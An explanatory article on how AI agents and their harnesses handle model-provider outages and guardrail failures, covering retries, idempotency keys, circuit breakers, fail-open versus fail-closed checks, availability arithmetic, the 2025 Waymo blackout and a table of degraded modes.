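# What AI agents do, and should do, when their model provider or guardrails fail

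## How an agent depends on its model provider and its guardrails

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. At each step, the model's output determines the next action, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Agents are already a large business. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate of $34 billion in annualized spending on AI coding applications by September 2026.

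Many companies that use agents rent the language model from a model provider, a company or service that runs the model and answers requests over a network. Many also add guardrails, which are checks outside the agent's model that can block or flag an input, an output or an action. Either the provider or a guardrail can fail while the agent is halfway through a job. The failures discussed here are faults and accidents, such as an overloaded server or a check that crashes, not deliberate attacks on guardrails.

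The harness is all the software around the model. It runs the agent's loop, calls tools and keeps state. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model proposes next steps, while the harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions are available and what happens after an error. When the provider goes down, no model is available to reason about the problem, so the agent can only do what a developer wrote into the harness beforehand.

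### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent has tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds through a payment company and sending email. The harness sends the model the context (the instructions and everything that has happened so far), runs whatever tool the model's output requests, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, describes this loop in general terms.

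| Step | What happens | Guardrail that may sit here |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint arrives | The harness receives the customer's message | Input filter |
| Model call 1 | The model returns a request to look up the order | |
| Tool call 1 | The shop's database returns the order: one kettle, $40 | Check on the tool's result |
| Model call 2 | The model returns a request to refund $40 | Check before the action, or a person's approval |
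| Tool call 2 | The payment company refunds $40 | |
| Model call 3 | The model returns a request to send an email, with the text | Check before the action |
| Tool call 3 | The mail service sends the email | |
| Model call 4 | The model returns a closing message that the case is resolved | Output filter |
| Later | A monitor goes through the log of the run | Monitoring afterwards |

This small job takes four model calls and three tool calls, and a realistic version would take more. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar refund task as an example of how to test an agent. The test also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and to refund no more than 100.

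A guardrail's position determines what it can prevent. An input filter can stop a forbidden request before the model runs, or it can run alongside the model to save time, in which case the model may start work on a message that the filter then rejects. In the agent software that OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. In the kettle case, the output filter would therefore check the closing message but not the email the customer reads, which the agent sends through a tool. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, and its tool guardrails run before and after every call to that tool.

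*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) proposes a guardrail that examines each tool call before it runs and returns one of three verdicts: pass, block or corrective feedback. If the agent gets feedback, it can revise the call and try again, up to a set limit. After that, the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person. Monitoring after a call has run can't stop a wrong refund from being paid, but it can flag the error and perhaps prompt someone to recover the money.

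### Why a failed call costs more here than on a web page

A reader can usually reload a failed web page without losing anything. Failures are a bigger problem for agents, partly because their runs are longer. If each model call succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a run of *n* calls finishes without an error with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per call, the kettle refund finishes without an error about 96% of the time, while a coding agent that makes 200 calls does so about 13% of the time. Real failures are not independent, since an outage affects every call made while it lasts. At the same average error rate, clustered failures affect fewer runs, but each affected run gets several errors in a row, and retrying immediately does little to help.

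The run also accumulates state, so a poor reply at the second model call becomes part of the input to the third and fourth. Some state lies outside the conversation, in files, running processes and the records of other companies' services. A harness can protect the state it controls by saving a checkpoint, a record of progress from which the agent can resume. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran the harness, the event log and the working files in one container (an isolated software environment), so the session was lost if the container failed. Its engineers then moved the log outside the harness. Now when a harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event.

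A checkpoint restores the agent's record of the world but doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken. If the harness crashes after sending a refund request but before logging the reply, the log ends with a request whose result is unknown.

That uncertainty is an old problem in computing. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payments company Stripe, lists three points at which a call between two computers can fail. The connection may never open, the server may fail partway through the work, or the work may succeed but the connection break before the reply arrives. Retrying is safe if the connection never opened. The other two failures can look identical to the caller, so a caller trying to pay a customer may not know whether the customer already has the money. Receiving an error message doesn't resolve this, and Stripe's *Advanced error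 handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returned a server error as indeterminate.

The usual remedy is to make the action idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the harness carries it out once or several times. Looking up an order is already idempotent. A refund becomes idempotent if the harness attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, and the payment company returns the stored result whenever it receives the same key again. Stripe keeps these keys for at least 24 hours. If the outcome is still unknown after that, Stripe advises stopping the retries and checking the records.

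After a lost reply, an agent's harness can resend the stored request, or it can pass the error back to the model and let the model write a new one. The new request may differ from the old, for example by adding postage to the refund, because a language model's output is partly random. Gunsilius and colleagues include that randomness in their formal definition of a coding agent. If the harness makes a new key for the new request, it may start a second refund, unless the payment company has some other safeguard. If it reuses the old key with a different amount, Stripe returns an error. The harness therefore has to use the same key for every attempt at a given refund and store that key somewhere that survives a crash.

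### The provider returns an error

A reply over HTTP, the protocol of the web, carries a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s generally mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem on the server. Four of them come up constantly with model providers:

- **200:** the request succeeded.
- **429:** too many requests. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined this code for a user who has sent too many requests in a given time, and allowed the server to add a "Retry-After" line stating how long to wait.
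- **500:** something unexpected went wrong inside the provider's systems.
- **503:** the service is unavailable. OpenAI's *Error codes* gives it for an overloaded model.

Actual errors don't always match the list. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* uses 529 for overload and 504 for a request that timed out. Sometimes no code arrives because the connection broke or the harness stopped waiting. A 429 can also mean that the customer has run out of credit or reached a spending limit, and OpenAI warns that retrying won't restore access in that case. When a caller's traffic has risen too quickly, OpenAI's list of error codes puts the "Slow Down" error under 503, while its guide to rate limits puts it under 429. A harness that relies on the number alone will sometimes wait for access that waiting won't restore, so it should also use the more specific error code in the body of the reply.

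Anthropic's official software library retries failed calls twice by default, waiting longer each time, so a brief error may never reach the harness's own logic. If the error persists, the harness must handle it by stopping, continuing to wait, or switching to a backup model or provider, which engineers call failover. The harness may also include a circuit breaker, a component that temporarily stops calls to a failing service.

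The harm depends on when the error occurs. If it occurs at model call 1, the customer waits longer for an answer. If it occurs at model call 3, the agent has already issued the refund but has not sent the email. A customer who hears nothing may well complain again, which starts a second run of the agent on an order already refunded.

### The provider returns success, and the output is worse

A status of 200 means the server accepted the request and returned a response. It doesn't indicate the response's quality. With streaming, where the reply arrives piece by piece, the server sends the 200 before the model has finished writing, and Anthropic notes that an error can still occur afterward.

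The harness can detect some bad replies by checking a field in the reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documents this field, which appears in every successful reply and shows why the model stopped. One value means the reply hit its length limit, which can cut off a tool request. Another means a refusal, and when Anthropic's safety classifiers refuse a request, the refusal arrives as a normal HTTP 200 response.

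Other replies are harder to catch. Claude models sometimes return an empty reply with the stop reason of a normally completed turn, which Anthropic says happens particularly after tool results. In the kettle case, this could happen after the refund succeeds and the harness passes the result to the model. A simple harness would then close the case without sending the email or showing an error. Such a harness is plausible, because a short sample loop on Anthropic's page treats any reply that isn't a tool request as the final response, although Anthropic tells developers elsewhere on the page always to check the stop reason.

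The worst case is a complete, fluent reply with a mistake in it. Say the model requests a refund of $400 for the $40 kettle. The status is 200, the stop reason is normal and the tool request is well formed. This is a silent failure, meaning it produces no error signal that anyone acts on. To catch it, something has to compare the agent's work with a record that the model didn't write. For the kettle, a guardrail in front of the refund tool could check the requested amount against the amount on the order. Anthropic makes the same distinction in testing between the transcript of a run and its outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

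### The guardrail returns no verdict

That guardrail is also software and can fail. Some guardrails are themselves calls to a language model, so a single outage can disable both the agent's model and its guardrail. If the agent and the guardrail use different models, the guardrail can fail alone, and the agent then keeps working at full ability, unchecked.

Suppose the check on the $400 refund times out. The harness has to treat the missing verdict as a yes or a no. A fail-open design lets through whatever the check would have examined, so the $400 goes out. A fail-closed design blocks every refund, including legitimate ones, until the check works again. Degraded mode is a middle option, a planned way of running with less ability or authority while a part is failing. The shop's agent might keep looking up orders and drafting replies while refunds wait for a person.

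Developers don't always make this choice knowingly. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library documented fail-open as the default. If a guardrail could not run, the library reported it as not triggered and the run continued. A stricter setting raised an error instead. The library also reported "not triggered" when a guardrail had examined a message and found it clean, so that result alone didn't show whether the check had run. The documentation called this default "fail-safe", a term engineers more often use for equipment that moves to a state in which it can wait without causing further harm. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead recommends failing closed if review times out or becomes unavailable.

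A check can also run without returning a verdict. In an example guardrail from OpenAI, a second model judges whether a message is a request for math homework. The guardrail blocks the message only if the answer is exactly "true", so an empty answer lets the message through.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how agents cope with these failures includes theory, incident statistics and case reports. Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much load retries add to an overloaded server, but not how often those assumptions hold. Incident statistics give frequencies, but most come from providers' own status pages, so they cover what a provider noticed and chose to publish. They seldom cover what happened inside customers' agents. Case reports do, and a good one proves that a failure can happen by tracing it from cause to damage, but the cases that become public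 are not a random sample.

Monitoring tests repeatedly send a model the same questions and analyze the answers statistically. They can detect that a model has changed while its name has stayed the same, but not whether the change harms a particular agent. Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because researchers can inject a fault, hold everything else fixed and compare harnesses. Researchers usually run these experiments in simulated shops and offices, with faults they thought of in advance.

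## Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers in theory

Before anyone sold access to a language model, engineers had already worked out how a program should behave when a service it calls over a network fails. Their arithmetic carries over well to agents, but their methods mostly assume that a failing service returns an error or doesn't answer at all. Those methods need changes for a service that can also fail by returning bad text.

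### How long to wait

A timeout is the longest time a caller will wait for a reply. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* bases the timeout on the share of healthy replies that a team is willing to abandon. If that share is 0.1%, the team sets the timeout at the 99.9th percentile of the service's response times. When response times cluster tightly, Amazon adds padding, because a slight slowdown could otherwise push many calls past the limit and cause callers to retry them all.

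Percentile-based timeouts are harder to set for language models because response time depends on how much the model writes. A timeout long enough for writing a report is far too long for a one-line request to look up an order, so a harness needs different limits for different kinds of call. At Amazon's false-timeout rate of 0.1%, a harness has an 18% chance of abandoning at least one healthy reply over a coding run of 200 calls.

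A long timeout also lets waiting calls pile up, and each one takes up memory and a connection. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of calls in flight as their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes, or *L* = *λW*. If the shop's agents together make 20 model calls a second and each call takes 3 seconds, an average of 60 calls are in flight. If the provider slows down until each call takes 60 seconds, that number rises to 1,200, even with no more customers. A harness with room for 400 would fill up within about 20 seconds. After that, order lookups and refunds would fail too if they used the same pool of connections.

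Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, describes a similar case. A system has 1,000 threads (slots for handling requests) and receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request takes a tenth of a second, so the system normally uses 100 threads. Then 5% of requests stop completing, and each holds its thread until it times out after 100 seconds. Those requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so the system runs out and fails about 80% of all requests, most of which would otherwise have succeeded.

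One defense is the bulkhead, named after the walls that divide a ship's hull. arc42's *Circuit Breaker*, an entry in a software architecture reference, describes it as giving each outside service its own pool of threads, so that one failing service can't use up all of them. Google suggests a similar limit for servers, such as letting no single client occupy more than 25% of the threads. If the shop reserves 100 of its 400 slots for the database and the payment company, a slow model provider can't block a refund that a person is issuing by hand.

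Timeouts also need to be consistent with one another. Google recommends setting one deadline for the whole request and passing the remaining time to each later call. If the first server allows 30 seconds and spends 7, the next gets 23. An agent whose customer will close the chat after a minute should not start a 60-second model call 50 seconds in, because the shop would pay for a reply the customer never sees.

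### How retries multiply

Retrying works well against brief, random faults. If each attempt fails independently 1% of the time, three attempts all fail one time in a million. But the Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish", because the caller uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. When the server is failing because it is overloaded, the extra requests make the failure worse.

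The extra load multiplies when several layers of software retry independently. A model call can pass through the provider's software library, the harness's own error handling and a job queue that restarts failed runs. If each layer makes three attempts, one request can turn into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. Anthropic's library already makes three attempts by default, because it retries twice. Google's example has four attempts at each of three layers, which makes 64 calls, and Amazon's article has three attempts at each of five layers, which makes 243.

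Retries add very little load on an ordinary day, so teams tend to overlook them. In the 27-call case, if each attempt fails independently with probability *f* and every layer stops at the first success, the average number of attempts per request is (1 − *f*²⁷)/(1 − *f*). That average is 1.1 when 10% of attempts fail, 2 when 50% fail, 9.4 when 90% fail, and 27 in a complete outage. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (2021), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), notes that a team watching only its daily error rate will conclude that more retries make the system better, even though they can turn a small outage into a retry storm.

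For agents, the count of 27 can understate the extra work. When a job queue restarts a run with no checkpoint, the run repeats the calls that had already succeeded. A coding run that fails at call 150 repeats 149 successful calls with each restart. Amazon usually retries at a single point, and warns in its article that retrying at the top of the stack can waste earlier work. An agent's earlier work is expensive to repeat, so the best single point is usually the individual model call, with retries turned off in the layers above.

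The model can add another layer of retries. If the harness passes an error back as text, the model may request the same tool again, and the harness will count that as a new request rather than a retry. Parallel tool calls make the problem worse. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that sends dozens of calls at once, exceeds its user's rate limit and spends the rest of the session with its own calls competing for quota. The post gives no measurements, but the mechanism follows from how rate limits work.

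### Spreading retries out and limiting them

The usual first remedy is exponential backoff, in which the caller waits longer after each failure, up to a cap. The wait before retry *k*, counting from zero, is min(cap, base × 2*ᵏ*). With a base of 1 second and a cap of 30 seconds, the first six waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 seconds.

If a hundred agents lose the provider at the same moment, this formula makes them all retry at the same moment too. Jitter spreads out their retries by adding a random element to the wait. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* lists several variants, crediting a 2015 article by Brooker. Full jitter picks a random wait between zero and the formula's value, which spreads retries most widely but lets some agents retry almost immediately. Equal jitter keeps half the wait fixed and randomizes the other half.

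Backoff delays retries but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff helps with short spikes, but it helps with long overloads only if it reduces the total work clients send. That happens when there are few clients and each waits for one request to finish before starting the next. But when new clients keep arriving, each makes its first attempt without having seen earlier failures. In his simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients, backoff between retries had almost no effect on the extra traffic.

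Whether slowing agents down relieves the provider depends on what triggers their requests. If fifty coding agents each wait for one model reply before requesting another, slowing them down reduces the load. A customer service agent starts a new run for every complaint, and complaints keep coming during an outage, so new requests keep arriving even if each run is slowed. A coding agent can also create this problem by splitting its task among many parallel helpers.

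For a long overload, the caller needs a retry budget, which limits retries across all its requests. Google's example allows a process 60 retries a minute, after which it doesn't retry failed requests. Amazon uses a token bucket: each retry uses a token, and each successful call puts back a fraction of one. If a success returns a tenth of a token, retries are plentiful while few calls fail. In a long outage, once the bucket has run down, retries add at most about 10% to the load. Amazon added this limit to its software libraries in 2016, and AWS's *Retry behavior* documents a retry quota as part of the default mode.

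Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, tested a token bucket in a simulation of clients calling a service that fails at random. The bucket performed much like three retries at low failure rates and added far less load than they did at high ones. But when Brooker divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients instead of 10, each client saw too few failures to drain its bucket, and the total load rose back toward that of clients making three retries without a bucket. Agents that each run in their own short-lived container have the same problem, because every new container starts with a full bucket. A shared gateway could hold one budget for all of them, although Brooker warns that sharing state makes a system considerably more complex. The simulation did not model overload, so it measured the extra load each policy creates but not the effect of that load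 on an overloaded server.

### The circuit breaker

Unlike a retry budget, a circuit breaker also stops first attempts. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularizing the idea and gives sample code with three states. The states' names come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current.

- **Closed:** calls go through as normal while the breaker counts failures. In Fowler's code, a success resets the count to zero and the fifth failure in a row opens the breaker.
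- **Open:** the breaker returns an error immediately, without contacting the service. The harness no longer ties up connections waiting for timeouts, and the service gets less traffic.
- **Half-open:** after a set time, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the waiting period starts again.

Fowler mentions other ways to set the threshold, such as a 50% failure rate, or 10 for timeouts but 3 for failed connections. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a time window. The choice greatly affects when the breaker trips. At 20 calls a second, a breaker that trips after five consecutive failures will take about 62 calls on average, or 3 seconds, to trip if the provider fails half its calls at random. If the provider fails only a fifth of its calls, the breaker will still trip after about 3,900 calls, or a little over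 three minutes, even though 80% of calls succeed. In a harness making one call a minute, it would take almost three days to trip at that same failure rate. A failure rate measured over a window depends less on traffic, although it still needs enough calls to be meaningful.

Tripping a circuit breaker can turn a partial outage into a complete one. If half of all attempts fail independently, a harness that makes three attempts gets an answer 87.5% of the time, while a harness with an open breaker gets no answers. An Amazon Builders' Library article also argues that breakers add a second mode of behavior that is hard to test, and that they can lengthen recovery considerably. Brooker simulated a compromise, a breaker that stops only retries and still sends every first attempt. It added no load at high failure rates, but it tripped at about half the intended failure rate because each of the 100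 clients used only its own small sample.

These objections apply fully to an agent with a single provider. They are weaker when the harness has a good backup, because an open breaker then sends calls to the backup and the agent keeps working.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Some overloads continue after their original cause is gone. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and callers retry those a second later on top of the normal traffic, so 10,200 requests arrive, then 10,300 the second after. If rejecting a request takes the server a lot of work, the overload may continue even when new requests fall back to 9,000 a second, because the retries alone can sustain it.

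*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this pattern metastable failure. In the definition that Brooker quotes, a trigger puts the system into "a bad state that persists even when the trigger is removed." Retries can sustain that state, and Brooker describes how queues can too. A brief fault creates a backlog, replies start arriving after callers have timed out, and the server stays fully busy producing replies that no one uses.

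Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derived a condition under which this can't happen. Let *C* be the system's normal capacity, *w*ₗ the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load, and *w*꜀ the largest factor by which overload can shrink the capacity. The system always recovers once the trigger ends if its normal load is below *C*/(*w*ₗ × *w*꜀). Two retries per request can triple the load, so a service that can handle 300 calls a second is safe below 100 if nothing shrinks its capacity. At 200 calls a second it normally works well but is vulnerable, meaning that a large or long enough shock can lock it into overload. With the 27-fold amplification described above, the safe level falls to 11 calls a second, and with unlimited retries there is no safe level.

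Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days. The reports often lacked detail, and the team had to use its judgment to classify them, so these figures don't give a rate for services in general. But at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade fit the pattern of a metastable failure.

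Fixing the trigger is not enough to end such a failure. Operators in over half the cases used load shedding, dropping some requests so that the rest could succeed. A server can do this by returning a 503 whenever too many requests are in flight. Google also suggests answering the newest requests first, since the people who sent the oldest have probably given up. Operators often have to shed a surprisingly large share of traffic. In another of Google's examples, servers that ran well at 10,000 requests a second begin crashing at 11,000. Once only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover.

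A single customer usually sends too little traffic to push a large model provider into this state or to get it out, but can easily push a smaller system into it, such as its own gateway or a backup account with a low rate limit. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) report that a retry storm locked them out of a backup provider. Where rejected calls count toward a rate limit, the limit behaves like a small server's capacity, and the same division gives a safe level of use. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining queueing models, simulators and emulators to find the danger zone before an outage occurs, though an agent operator could begin with the one-line formula.

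### How much a backup adds

A backup provider is useful only if it is working when the main one fails. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) defines availability as the average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. It also shows that when either of two services is enough and they fail independently, the fraction of time both are down is the product of their individual downtime fractions. The availabilities themselves are multiplied when both services are necessary.

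Take providers and guardrails that are each available 99.5% of the time:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two providers, independent failures | 1 − 0.005² | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, a tenth of downtime in common | 1 − (0.0005 + 0.0045²) | about 99.95% | 4.6 hours |
| One provider and a guardrail that must answer | 0.995 × 0.995 | about 99.0% | 87 hours |
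| Two independent providers and one such guardrail | 0.999975 × 0.995 | about 99.5% | 44 hours |

The third row matters most to anyone buying a backup. A small overlap raises the combined downtime about twentyfold and accounts for some 96% of the downtime that remains. Treynor and colleagues say that the correlation between real systems is never zero, and that distance between sites doesn't guarantee independence. Two model providers may rent from the same cloud company or rely on the same network. Failover also links providers, because when one goes down its customers all move to the others, which may then overload. Outages at different providers did overlap in September 2026.

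The last row shows that a second provider can't compensate for a single guardrail. If the guardrail fails open instead, the agent stays available but runs unchecked whenever the guardrail alone is down, which is about 44 hours a year with one provider. Treynor and colleagues count each shared dependency once, so if the guardrail uses the same provider as the agent and fails only when that provider fails, it doesn't reduce the agent's availability any further.

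All these figures assume that the harness switches instantly and the backup can do the job. They also leave out the length of each outage, which matters a great deal for long runs. A provider with 99.5% availability might have hour-long outages about every 200 hours, or three-minute outages about every 10 hours. If outages begin at random, an hour-long agent run that starts while the service is up has a 0.5% chance of interruption in the first case and almost 10% in the second. The backoff schedule given earlier, with waits of 1 to 30 seconds, gives up after about a minute, before most three-minute outages end. Adding five more 30-second waits would extend it past three minutes.

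### When the health check passes and the user's request fails

Failover and circuit breakers both depend on detecting that a service is unhealthy. In a gray failure, different observers reach different conclusions about whether it is. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a commentary on a 2017 paper, describes a service that passes test requests sent from inside its datacenter while users outside can't get through an overwhelmed firewall. The talk *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures* treats this difference in what observers see as the defining feature.

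A common health check for a model provider would send a short prompt and wait for any reply. It could pass in under a second while requests with long contexts time out, and an agent halfway through a job sends mostly long contexts. Pandey and Singh describe a case in which neither provider was at fault at the moment of failure. The main provider had an 11-second outage, and the router switched to a backup. The backup returned a 200 and every health check passed, but the router had not forwarded the conversation, so the user had to start again.

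The harness is well placed to close this gap because it handles the real requests. It can measure how many of them get a complete, usable reply within the time allowed, rather than relying on a separate probe.

### Breakers that trip on bad output

An ordinary breaker would record the $400 refund request for a $40 kettle as a success, and Fowler's version would then reset its failure count. The breaker needs a broader definition of failure. Apache Polygene, a software framework, lets developers define which errors its breaker counts, so that a lost database connection can trip it but a badly written query does not. A harness can apply the same idea to a model's replies. Once a reply is complete, the harness checks that the requested tool exists, that the arguments have the right form and that the refund is no larger than the order. If a check fails, the harness rejects the reply and the breaker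 counts a failure.

The threshold must allow for the model's normal error rate. Suppose 2% of replies usually fail validation, and the breaker checks them in batches of 50. With a limit of 5 failures per batch, a healthy model would trip the breaker in about one batch in 300, which at 20 calls a second means a false alarm about every 13 minutes. With a limit of 10, false alarms would come less than once a year. With this higher limit, if the failure rate rose to 20%, each batch would have a 56% chance of tripping the breaker, so detection would usually take a few seconds.

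This calculation treats failures as independent, but an agent's failures often aren't. A run whose context contains a corrupted document may produce an invalid request every time the harness retries it. Google's chapter describes a similar problem called the "Query of Death", a request whose contents crash the server that handles it. Counting each run once per batch keeps one bad document from cutting off every customer. The breaker can also disconnect a healthy provider if a developer renames a tool and forgets to update the validator, because every correct reply will then fail the check.

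Validation catches only the errors its rules cover. It can check the size of a refund against the shop's records, but those records can't show whether a summary is fair or a plan is sensible, so a decline in the quality of summaries or plans won't trip the breaker.

A circuit breaker that records success when the 200 status arrives will miss every streamed reply that breaks off midway. The harness should wait until the stream ends properly before recording the result or acting on any tool request. It also needs a timeout on the gap between chunks, since a stalled stream may otherwise stay open until the overall time limit. If the customer has already read half an answer, a retry may produce a different one. Pandey and Singh did not test streaming, but they note that voice agents must often switch providers in the middle of a reply.

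A normal circuit breaker collects too little evidence to show that reply quality has recovered. One successful trial call is reasonable evidence that a server is answering again, but if a fifth of its replies are still bad, a single trial will look fine 80% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply, the harness needs 14 trials at that failure rate, 59 if one reply in twenty is bad, and 299 if one in a hundred is. The trials should also resemble the agent's real work, because a short prompt makes a poor health check.

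## Choosing between stopping, continuing and doing less

A developer has to decide in advance what an agent will do with work in progress when a circuit breaker opens or a guardrail stops responding. The right choice depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

Engineers distinguish between fail-safe and fail-operational systems. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a safe state, where it can wait without causing further harm. For example, a railway signal may turn red when it loses power. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, which is necessary when it can't reach a safe state. An airliner can't stop in midair, so it carries duplicate flight computers.

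Reaching a safe state often requires some working equipment too. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, includes an example of a self-driving car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to come to a safe stop. Similarly, if the model goes down between the kettle refund and the email, the agent's harness can finish the job only if it can send a message without the model, for example from a stored template.

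*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes computer security's version of this idea, called fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed. The homework guardrail described earlier follows the riskier pattern because it blocks a message only if the answer is exactly "true". If it let messages through only when the answer was exactly "false", an empty answer would stop the message. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They also counted an intruder's blocking of legitimate users as a security violation, so they didn't treat refusal as harmless.

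### When a stopped car is safe

J3016 defines a car's safe state, the "minimal risk condition", as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop in its travel lane, pull out of traffic or return to a depot. In *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, the choice depends on the setting and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once.

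In a 2022 post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith objected that J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard. If the condition is whatever stop the system can manage, any system that can stop at all will achieve it. Smith proposed separating the *attainable* condition, the best this system can do now, from the *expected* condition, the best a working system could do in the same vehicle and place. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expected condition. If a deer strike destroys the sensors of an otherwise drivable car, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but it has still failed to meet the expected condition.

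The same distinction applies to agents. If the payment company is down, no harness can complete the refund, and the most it can be expected to do is keep the request on record and wait. But if the harness issues the refund and then stops because it has no model to write the email, the stop counts as a failure of the harness, since it could have used a template.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping in the road. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of cars in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

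Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic for an answer. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, according to Waymo's testimony to the city, the overload came in the evening, after the cars had handled the early part of the blackout without much trouble. The confirmation check therefore behaved like a fail-closed guardrail that had run out of capacity.

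*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could account for several stoppages. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing to the same regulator, the City of San Francisco cited reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and cautioned that city records couldn't give a complete picture.

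The human backup was overloaded too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency director said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. Waymo attributed the hotline delays to the same surge in requests from its cars, according to a summary of the city's hearing by the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

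Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. A car parked at the curb was in a safe state, but one stopped in an intersection was not. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* used it to argue for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, and noted that some of the taxis were blocking others. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one confused car but can be dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once.

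The Waymo case shows that stopping also does harm, and how much depends on where the system stops and how many others stop with it. It doesn't prove that the cars should have crossed without confirmation. A single wrong crossing could kill someone, and Waymo's account leaves out how many of the 7,000 crossings a person had confirmed.

A second fleet failed in a similar way three months later, on March 31, 2026, when more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police found no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). The doors could open, but GDN Online reported that some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic.

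Waiting can also use up something the system needs. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) described dozens of Waymo cars stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, some of which ran out of power and needed a tow. Similarly, while an agent waits, its login may expire, or the payment company may delete the idempotency key that made a retry safe, which Stripe can do after 24 hours.

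### Six degraded modes

A developer has more options than letting the agent continue or making it stop. The table lists six, starting with the one that leaves the agent the most authority.

| Mode | What the agent can still do | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a backup model | Everything | A second provider, tests of the agent on its model, and a harness that passes on the whole conversation |
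| Continue read-only | Look things up and draft replies | A list of tools that change nothing, and a login limited to them |
| Queue the work | Accept requests and act on them later | Storage that survives a crash, idempotency keys and an expiry time for each job |
| Hand it to a person | Nothing until the person acts | Trained staff with time to spare, and a case summary the harness can produce without a model |
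| Stop at a checkpoint | Nothing until someone restarts it | Checkpoints at points where waiting is harmless, and an alert |
| Undo | Reverse its own earlier actions | A log of every action, and a tested way to reverse each one |

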